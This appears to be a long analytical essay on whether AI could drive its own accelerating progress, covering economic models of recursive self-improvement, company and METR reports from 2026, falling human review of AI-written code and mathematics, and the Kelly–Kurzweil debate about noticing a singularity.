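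Four of the five values are above 1, but several problems weaken them as evidence for an explosion. The range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both fading progress and progress that becomes infinite after 18 months. Epoch measured research effort by counting people who had published on the subject, without accounting for how good they were or how hard they worked. The chess programs, logic solvers and linear programming generally don't use deep learning, the method behind today's AI. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a system needs, not how much computing power.

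Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Better ways of using a trained model, such as giving it tools or fine-tuning it for a job, multiply the gains from better training, which might double *r*. Counting new abilities as well as efficiency might double it again. Their best guess is therefore between 1 and 4. But all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly, so they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

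Each of these adjustments is about as large as the difference Eth and Davidson are trying to detect. Their final range runs from 0.5 to 2, or from half the critical value to twice it. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, while at 2, progress becomes infinite within two years. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30–60% if AI takes over all AI research, chips stay fixed and people don't intervene. That seems fair, since the evidence centres almost exactly on the critical value.

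### Computing power for experiments

Doubling efficiency would double the speed of research, as the standard model assumes, if research were only thinking. But AI researchers also run experiments, which use a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

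A second number, *q*, can represent this. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to S^q, with *q* equal to 1 in the standard model. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − q) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* times *q* is more than 1.

For example, suppose that doubling the number of researchers without doubling their experiments makes research only 26% faster. Then *q* is one-third, and *r* would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay also made up roughly one-third of the cost of training AI models. Under standard assumptions, an input's share of cost shows how much adding more of it would help. If experiments are even harder to replace with thinking, *q* falls further as machine researchers multiply.

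But better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If every doubling of efficiency halves the computing power needed for a useful experiment, the same chips can run twice as many, and *q* returns to 1. Eth and Davidson add that machine researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and learn more from small tests. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. However, useful experiments may need to grow with the best systems. Once the best model is the size of a hypothetical GPT-12, researchers may learn little from testing ideas on one the size of GPT-3.

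Direct evidence is scarce. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can replace the computing power used in experiments, based on changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could give teams random amounts of staff and computing power and see which matters more. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

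Some algorithms may also work only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the efficiency of pretraining (the long first stage of training a model) improved by 1.5 times a year in small models and 2.5 times in the largest. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the possible consequence with an extreme formula, in which *A* is the quality of algorithms, *T* is training computing power and *C* is capability:

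C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms raise capability only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, capability stays at *T*² unless somebody adds chips. If AI worked like this, even unlimited research by AI systems couldn't cause an explosion on fixed hardware. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies were building larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different algorithms.

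Training also takes time. If every new system needs two months of training, progress can't become infinite, just as fixed hardware delays prevented infinite growth in the speed-doubling argument. Companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If each run takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months, and at 75%, into eight months. But gains used for shorter runs aren't available for better models, so the acceleration slows. Davidson estimates that training could make the time from full automation of AI research to superhuman AI up to three times as long.

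### Limits on parallel research

Even with unlimited experiments, a million researchers may not finish a project a thousand times faster than a thousand would. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), by the Epoch economist Phil Trammell, begins with a difference between goods and ideas. Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one idea. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

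Standard models already allow for some duplicated effort, as do estimates of *r* from fields where many people work at the same time. But in these models, every doubling of researchers speeds progress up by the same proportion, however many there are already, so any speed is possible with enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible. A robot factory's productivity would not double in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers joined it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds.

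He therefore adds "parallelization technology", his term for anything that helps people or machines divide, coordinate and combine research. Examples include Anthropic's tools for running teams of AI agents and a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once. The useful amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology. Researchers were usually scarcer in the past, so historical estimates of *r* provide little information about the limit set by the technology.

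Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of machine research, the usual result still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. In the notation used here, his ceiling lowers *q*. The table shows the effect when *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes six months.

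| A doubling of AI efficiency makes research faster by | *q* | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | infinite after about 20 months |
| 68% | 0.75 | infinite after about 38 months |
| 41% | 0.5 | a doubling every six months |
| 26% | 0.33 | each doubling takes 12% longer than the last |

An *r* above 1 is therefore still necessary for a software explosion but no longer enough.

Trammell argues that AI companies cannot run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. The example is a model with ten trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Researchers must choose which experiments to run, and to choose well they have to wait for earlier results. More chips can run more experiments side by side, but they don't finish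 any single training run sooner, because its steps depend on one another.

Machines have an advantage over human researchers because new copies start with everything the original knew and can share code and results without years of education. Trammell expects the change from human to machine researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together, but that number would still have a ceiling. Copies also tend to think alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Better training could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

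Nobody knows how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task for the same length of time, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. He also notes that smarter machine researchers could speed up research even if their number stayed the same. His ceiling therefore limits only one way of accelerating research, though it is the main one in most models.

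### The feedback in 2026

The models discussed so far describe AI that does all AI research. Cunningham and eight other economists tried to estimate how strong the feedback already is while people still do much of the work. They asked whether progress could keep accelerating if outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power for training, stopped growing.

The calculation starts from estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs (researchers and chips) have both roughly tripled every year, which makes the returns to research about 1. Progress then accelerates only if doubling efficiency also doubles the speed of research. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's Capabilities Index, so each point must speed up research by about 15%.

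Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, or about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research 48% faster instead of twice as fast, and *q* is a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appeared to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would make the feedback weaker still.

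This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain estimates. One estimate they cite has efficiency improving tenfold a year once all stages of training are counted. If that is right and research inputs only tripled, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7% a point, below the 9% they estimate each point was worth. Recent points may also have been worth more than early ones. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those was worth about 19%. The calculation could also be wrong in the other direction, because research inputs may have grown faster than assumed, which would make the returns to research lower. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

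Two of the nine wrote in the METR note that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because none of the evidence for bottlenecks was overwhelming. The calculation also leaves out the revenue and investment that better AI brings in. That money pays for more chips, which could sustain an acceleration even if software feedback alone were too weak. But such an acceleration would probably be slower, since companies have to build and power the chips.

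Feedback could also bring a short spurt instead of a lasting acceleration. If software uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, perfect software can only double the chip's output. AI might quickly finish such improvements and then have to wait for progress on parts of the research it can't do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an AI to a robot that helps with a harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. A spurt might also mainly improve skills that are easy to test, such as optimising code, so AI research could accelerate for a while with little effect on most of the economy.

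### Systems that improve themselves

A few experiments test the loop directly on a small scale. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an overview on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, describes AIDE², a system that worked unattended for eight days and found seven successive improvements to itself. The improved versions also did better on tasks they hadn't seen. But nobody has shown that they were better at finding the next improvement, which an intelligence explosion requires.

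*递归自我改进* (2026), a later overview on the same site, 虎嗅网, reports a case closer to the core of an AI system. A model with 27 billion parameters edited its own parameters, kept improving for eight rounds, and gained 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems. Smaller models gained nothing or damaged themselves. In another set of experiments, checking whether changes worked accounted for 75% to 94% of the cost. If that were typical, and checking got no cheaper, making all the other work free would reduce the cost of an improvement by at most a quarter.

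OpenAI uses its own measure to score how well a model can contribute to AI research, with tasks such as fixing research systems and running machine-learning experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% in July 2026, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. As the earlier Chinese overview points out, OpenAI hasn't published the full tasks or their weights, and the score doesn't show how close AI is to improving itself without help.

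### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude could lead a piece of work without making it faster. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the point of compressing two years of progress into one.

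Other figures from Anthropic show that a large gain in writing code can lead to a much smaller gain in improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Engineers were each merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but staff reported only a fourfold gain in productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high.

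OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. *Research acceleration*, a later OpenAI update, reports more modest results for agents working alone. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models.

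These results count against the reading of Ramez Naam, a writer sceptical about recursive self-improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he saw no upward trend in OpenAI's results on real research tasks up to September. The later figures rose clearly, though they may cover different tasks. Rising success still doesn't show that the whole research process has accelerated, so Naam's more general doubt remains reasonable.

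OpenAI's researchers are also spending far more on agents. A chart described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily use rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI says it had reached $2,400 at list prices by October. But spending could rise this fast even if most of the extra work were of little value.

OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, which gives a better idea of how much the agents help. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If a team with 60% of its people plus agents can do as much as the full team without them, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. That gain is substantial but well below the fourfold estimate at Anthropic, although the two companies asked different questions at different times.

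Google's results are similarly uneven. 虎嗅网 reports that AI writes more than 75% of the company's production code, but that only 11.9% of proposed code changes involve very little human interaction. The personal blog post *2027* quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was starting to get onto the self-improvement "treadmill", though his remark is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

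### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important measurement came in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, with access to staff, confidential research and test scores for unreleased models. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The best estimate is close to the threshold that Anthropic had said in August it hadn't crossed.

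*Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, from Romanian television's Știrile ProTV, gives a central estimate that AI progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with research. It found no conclusive evidence of an obstacle that would slow progress in the following year, but found that AI could not yet make very large contributions to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

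Suppose progress once ran at a speed of 1 and now runs at 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without its help would run at about 1.2, so AI makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. The effect on research work must be larger. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) explains that AI's help with research doesn't directly give a company more chips or data, which also drive progress. If half of the earlier progress came from computing power and that half stayed the same, progress from research would have to become 2.8 times as fast to reach a total of 1.9. Research work would have to speed up even more, because the easiest discoveries are made first.

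There are good reasons to treat the estimate with caution. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and that it appeared about two weeks before the company's planned stock-market listing, at a hoped-for value of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement more than they should have to. The estimate covers easily measured tasks, where a spurt would be most likely to appear.

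The result also differs from Epoch's public index, which rose more steadily and shows no comparable doubling up to September. Both could be right, because METR studied one company and had scores for three internal models stronger than any available to the public. Other companies may not have sped up, or the public index may not yet reflect the change.

In METR's data, Anthropic's scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. This is strong evidence that AI progress at one company sped up, and moderate evidence that AI caused most of the speedup. It doesn't establish that the feedback has passed the threshold for a lasting acceleration, because AI could have taken over a large batch of work once, after which progress would continue at a new steady pace. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the rate of progress would have to keep increasing as the models improve, without ever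 more people and chips.

### Forecasts of full automation

In *Automating AI Research*, a newsletter from May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a chance of more than 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. One of his reasons is a test in which Anthropic's models speed up the code that trains a small language model. The models made the code 2.9 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person is expected to need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

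The test covers a narrow task with an easily checked result. On a broader task, in which AI further trains existing models to improve their performance, the best systems scored about half as high as human researchers. Clark accepts that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas and that it's unclear how much research, as opposed to engineering, it can automate. But he thinks most progress in AI comes from making systems larger, finding what breaks and fixing it, so an uncreative AI could still improve itself, though more slowly.

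A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Clark and others gives a similar date more cautiously. Its tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, the Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported.

Cunningham and colleagues stress, however, that full automation is different from acceleration. Even if an AI could build its successor without help, each doubling could still take longer than the last if *r* times *q* is below 1.

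## What happens to human research when machines do more of it

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined the end of original human research in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story in *Nature* written as a journal editorial. In the story, nobody has sent the journal an original result for 25 years. "Metahumans", people whose parents chose gene therapy for them before birth, dominate research and share their findings through a digital link that ordinary brains can't use. Some human scientists have left the field. The rest practise hermeneutics, or interpretation. They decipher translations of metahuman papers, take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work, and observe metahuman laboratories from a distance with a detector they don't understand.

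The story is fiction, and its superior minds are enhanced humans, not machines, so it isn't evidence of what AI will do. But it clearly illustrates one version of the claim that human progress slows, in which original human research stops entirely. The fictional editor is fairly cheerful about this and argues that interpretation still adds to human knowledge. 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a blog post about the story, calls this kind of science "oddly familiar".

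People who say that human progress will slow may mean only that human research will keep its old pace but make up a smaller share of the total, as in the speed-doubling argument. For human research itself to slow, something else would have to happen. Researchers might leave, lose their skills or spend their time checking what machines produce. Human research could also speed up because people learn from machines.

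The evidence is easier to interpret if we separate producing a result, verifying that it is correct, and understanding it well enough to explain and reuse it. Chiang's scientists can no longer produce or understand results at the frontier, but they have little trouble verifying them because the devices work. In 2026, people have often had trouble verifying results before they had trouble producing or understanding them.

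### Checking code

Programming makes up much of AI research, and programmers leave detailed records of who wrote and checked each change. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used such records in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* to follow 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a one-year goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer completed, and the company met it in the tenth month. The average active developer's monthly submissions rose from 21.2 changes to 44.3, and by the end of the study period the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

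Across the whole company, the number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. People had reviewed 89% of changes and now reviewed 68%. The share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives rough numbers of changes:

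| What people did with each change | Early 2025 (per 100 changes) | April 2026 (same scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote comments | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People did more checking in total, but their checking covered a smaller share of changes. They commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, mostly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

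Human verification fell behind code production here, and understanding probably did too, because programmers also learn how their colleagues' code works by reviewing it. This doesn't seem to have harmed the company yet. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that such measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain.

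The study doesn't show an absolute slowdown in human work, because developers finished far more changes even though AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion. It is less certain how much of the gain came from AI. The main estimate is that AI made each developer 1.46 times as productive by this measure, but one alternative method gives only about 1.14. The company also offered unusually favourable conditions, with no limits on spending for AI tools.

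Public code shows a similar pattern, with some complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI research code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and that rate barely changed. The rate for changes with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. In the category of "fleet operators", whose work shows heavy automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

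*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent-written changes in popular projects had no recorded review. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments. Maintainers can read a change without recording a review, so people may have looked at more of this code than was recorded.

### 722 manuscripts in a day

Mathematical results should be the easiest to verify, because a computer can check a sufficiently detailed proof line by line. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claimed some progress on about 9% of them.

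Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions in 63% of the 372 cases and solutions to special cases in another 27%. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

About 42% of the main results have a complete formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, which leaves about 216 without one. If each of these took a specialist a month to check, one person would need 18 years to check them all. The model's work on the same results, at three hours each, comes to 27 days. The month is only an illustration, but checking would still take far longer than the model's work even if the figure were much lower.

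A formal proof also needs people. Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the rules of mathematics, but someone has to confirm that the statement means the same as the original problem. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had done this for the collection by 10 October.

Some results need much less of this work than others. The most striking one concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the interesting zeros have a real part of 1/2. Mathematicians already knew that their real parts lie between 0 and 1, but couldn't rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width within that range. The 199-page manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so there is little room for a mismatch between the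 statement and the claim. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the formal check.

A manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem is harder to verify. It concerns whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new manuscripts in the same release that nobody had confirmed, so a reader has to check all three.

Errors appeared almost immediately. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one affected the other two, and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts in a day.

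Mathematicians were impressed by some of OpenAI's results but unhappy with how hard they were to read. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who found a paper solving one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. The writer also asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and it called the proof a serious hallucination. The proof may still be correct, but the response suggests that an ordinary chatbot is a poor substitute for a formal check or an expert.

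The mathematician Terence Tao warns that a shortage of proofs could turn into an overload, with results arriving faster than people can absorb them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. He thinks mathematicians would still decide which results matter and what the field should work on next. OpenAI consulted an advisory group linked to the Institute for Advanced Study before releasing hundreds of mathematical results generated by an AI model. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group called publication a first step in human understanding, not the end of it, and said that its involvement was not an endorsement.

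In mathematics, verification may catch up with the production of proofs. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17, about a fifth as long, to formalise and check it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, called it "apparently" solved but has its own long review process. If machines learn to formalise everything they prove, people will have fallen behind on understanding proofs rather than on checking them.

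The release doesn't show that human mathematics has slowed. Mathematicians who read the manuscripts have less time for their own problems, but nobody has measured how much time this takes, and some will benefit from it. Many existing theorems rely on assumptions about the zeta function that nobody had proved. Leech and colleagues note that if the new result holds, many of these theorems would become unconditional, which would immediately strengthen work done years ago. A follow-up paper had appeared by 10 October.

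### When machines fall short

Machines do less well when nobody can say in advance what a correct answer would look like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the data a model sees. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

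They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well, searching the literature, fixing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments without human help, but their judgement was much worse. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but chose a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have been conclusive, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

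In this case production lagged behind verification, the opposite of what happened in mathematics. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running the better experiments they needed. It would still be premature to rely on those AI reviewers, because both papers were bad and the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

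Two papers are a small sample, and the human graders knew that AI had written the work and had already answered the same question in their own way. Two of the project's leaders, Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that AI will transform society quickly. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, and the predictions that the team collected beforehand weren't uniformly pessimistic or accurate. Their collaborators gave the agents a median 30% chance of producing a paper worth accepting. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on engineering problems, but they didn't. Stronger models have appeared since, so the result describes mid-2026 and may already be too pessimistic.

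As long as machines have this mixture of abilities, they should speed up human research more than they replace it. A researcher who can hand over the engineering can test more ideas. The benefit shrinks if the machines return many polished but worthless papers, because an expert needs days to grade one properly.

### What Go players learned

The best evidence that people can learn from superhuman machines comes from Go. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have played. Human moves became significantly better after AlphaGo beat the best players. Professionals also played more moves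 that nobody had recorded before, and a larger share of these new moves were good than before AlphaGo's wins.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi and colleagues compared about 750,000 moves by 1,242 professional Go players before and after strong Go programs became publicly available. Afterward, the players made fewer errors, and their worst mistakes were less serious. They improved most early in the game, when uncertainty is greatest, and young players improved more than older ones.

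In Go, production, verification and understanding seem to have improved together. I would not expect research to improve in the same way automatically, because Go players can use a program to learn immediately how good each move is in any position, as often as they like, and researchers rarely have a tool like that. In October 2026 mathematicians had finished papers from a model they couldn't use, and OpenAI had published condensed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 families. That puts them closer to Chiang's scientists than to Go players, at least until OpenAI releases the model.

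There are some early signs of a similar benefit in research. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, by cpwalker, mentions a *New Scientist* report from January 2026 that amateurs were using AI to solve long-standing mathematical problems, which amazed professionals. It also describes how GPT-5.2 found a pattern in the mathematics of particle collisions that physicists had studied for 40 years. These are anecdotes about people getting results with a machine's help. The Go studies show a stronger benefit, because people got better at the task themselves.

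The Go player Lee Sedol, whom AlphaGo beat in 2016, retired three years later and said that even the best human player could not defeat AI. One retirement is weak evidence about a whole profession, and I know of no good count of researchers who have quit for the same reason.

There is some evidence of lost skills, but it comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found such growths fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else could have contributed to the fall.

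The difference between the doctors and the Go players may come from how they used the machines. Professional Go players study with a program but compete without it, so they need to remember what they learned. A doctor with AI on the screen doesn't need to, and neither does a researcher who will still have AI agents tomorrow.

### More papers, and perhaps less progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue that AI could help individual scientists and still slow science as a whole. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox, in which the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while progress, by the measures they consider, stayed constant or slowed. If science is limited by something other than how fast people write papers, writing them faster won't speed up progress.

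They give several reasons to think AI could make the queue longer. It lets people use methods they don't understand, and the two had already found hundreds of papers with errors in their use of machine learning. Good predictions can also keep a wrong theory in use. Ancient astronomers kept adding circles to an Earth-centred model to match the planets' motions, and a neural network could have kept the fit good for even longer.

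The paradox is real, but it has another possible explanation. If good ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad argues, scientists would need to write more papers to make the same progress, even if every paper were useful. The increase in papers would then be sustaining progress, and AI that helped scientists produce more of them would help. Comparing the number of papers with measures of progress can't show which explanation is correct.

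*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. The differences in papers and citations probably overstate AI's effect, because ambitious scientists may be more likely to adopt it. The study also covers decades of older machine-learning methods, so it isn't mainly about chatbots.

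Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, looked specifically at AI writing tools. Researchers who seemed to use them posted about a third more papers on the main preprint server for physics and mathematics, and over 50% more on those for biology and social science. Unlike Hao and colleagues, they found signs that research was broadening, with users drawing on a more diverse range of earlier work. Both results can be true, because a chatbot can lead someone to an obscure paper while machine-learning methods attract scientists to questions that already have plenty of data.

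Persuasion's *The real reason science is broken* describes a small version of the narrowing in college admissions essays. In a comparison of over 2,000 essays, each additional human essay added more new ideas to the pool than each additional AI essay, and the gap widened as the pool grew. A larger number of AI-written papers could make up for less variety in each batch, but this evidence suggests the number would have to be much larger.

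Verification has again fallen behind most clearly. Reviewers used to get some information from the writing itself, because people who wrote carefully had often done careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that this no longer holds for papers written with AI help, among which more sophisticated language went with a lower chance of publication. Reviewers now have more papers to read and one less quick way to tell which deserve their time.

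## How the transition would look to people living through it

People can live through a great change without recognising it until afterwards. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay he wrote in 2006 and reposted in 2026, Kevin Kelly argues that this would be true of any technological singularity. He thinks it will always seem about to happen, even after it has happened.

Kelly argues partly that an exponential looks steepest at the right-hand edge of any ordinary chart, so extending the chart by ten years moves the steep part ten years later. He concludes that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, he too would have found the singularity just ahead.

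The rest of Kelly's argument would apply to any curve. He thinks people can recognise a new level of organisation only after they reach it, because they need the new level to perceive it. His favourite example is language. He imagines a caveman excitedly telling his friends around the fire that they are all talking, and the friends assuming he is drunk. Kelly still held this view in September 2026, when he discussed it on a podcast that Gilman (2026) describes in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*.

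Language is a poor guide to a takeoff, though. It probably developed over many thousands of years, so no speaker lived through the whole change. People who lived through a takeoff of a few years would remember what came before. Newspaper readers in August 1945 could see right away that the atomic bomb had changed war.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that exponential growth is smooth, that it looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity is not a discrete event. But he said that infinity was irrelevant. His metaphor was the event horizon around a black hole, not the infinitely dense centre, and he used it to mean only that people would find it hard to see what lay beyond.

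Ray Kurzweil argues that smooth growth becomes explosive once it reaches a level that transforms the world. His example is the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three annual doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second had far greater consequences.

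This is a good answer to Kelly's mirage, because growth can reach a level that matters in the world even if the curve itself has no special point. A network of 80 million computers that doubles every year reaches eight billion, about one for every person alive today, in less than seven years, whatever scale is used to plot the growth.

Kurzweil's event horizon metaphor, however, supports Kelly's view more than his own, because it suggests that people could cross into the singularity without knowing it. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Nick Bostrom says that someone who falls into a black hole and crosses the horizon can never return, but everything still seems the same to them as before. A blog post, *The event horizon is near*, adds that the horizon always appears to be further down to someone falling in.

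The two men also disagreed about a chart from Kurzweil's book. The chart shows the shrinking gaps between major events in evolution and technology, with both axes logarithmic and time counted back from the present. The blogger Kevin Drum extended its straight line to his own day and found that the singularity should already be happening. Kurzweil called this "utterly invalid", because a trend can be extended only when time is on a linear scale. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step might cover nine-tenths of the remaining time to the present, so the line never reaches the present or any later date.

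Kurzweil is right about the extension, but the chart has another problem that supports Kelly. Its line runs at roughly 45 degrees, which means that the gap between events is a fixed fraction of their distance from the present. Events spaced this way follow a hyperbola that ends on the day somebody drew the chart. An event that was 10,000 years old in 2000 was already 9,800 years old in 1800, so choosing a different day hardly affects most of the points, and Franklin's line could have looked almost as straight as Kurzweil's.

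### An end date that doesn't move

Kelly's mirage depends on growth being exponential. On a plain hyperbola, each doubling takes half the remaining time, so the time left after a doubling equals the time it took. People could therefore calculate the end date from the last doubling alone.

The table applies this rule to an exponential that doubles every 20 years and to a hyperbola that ends in 2040, a date chosen only for illustration.

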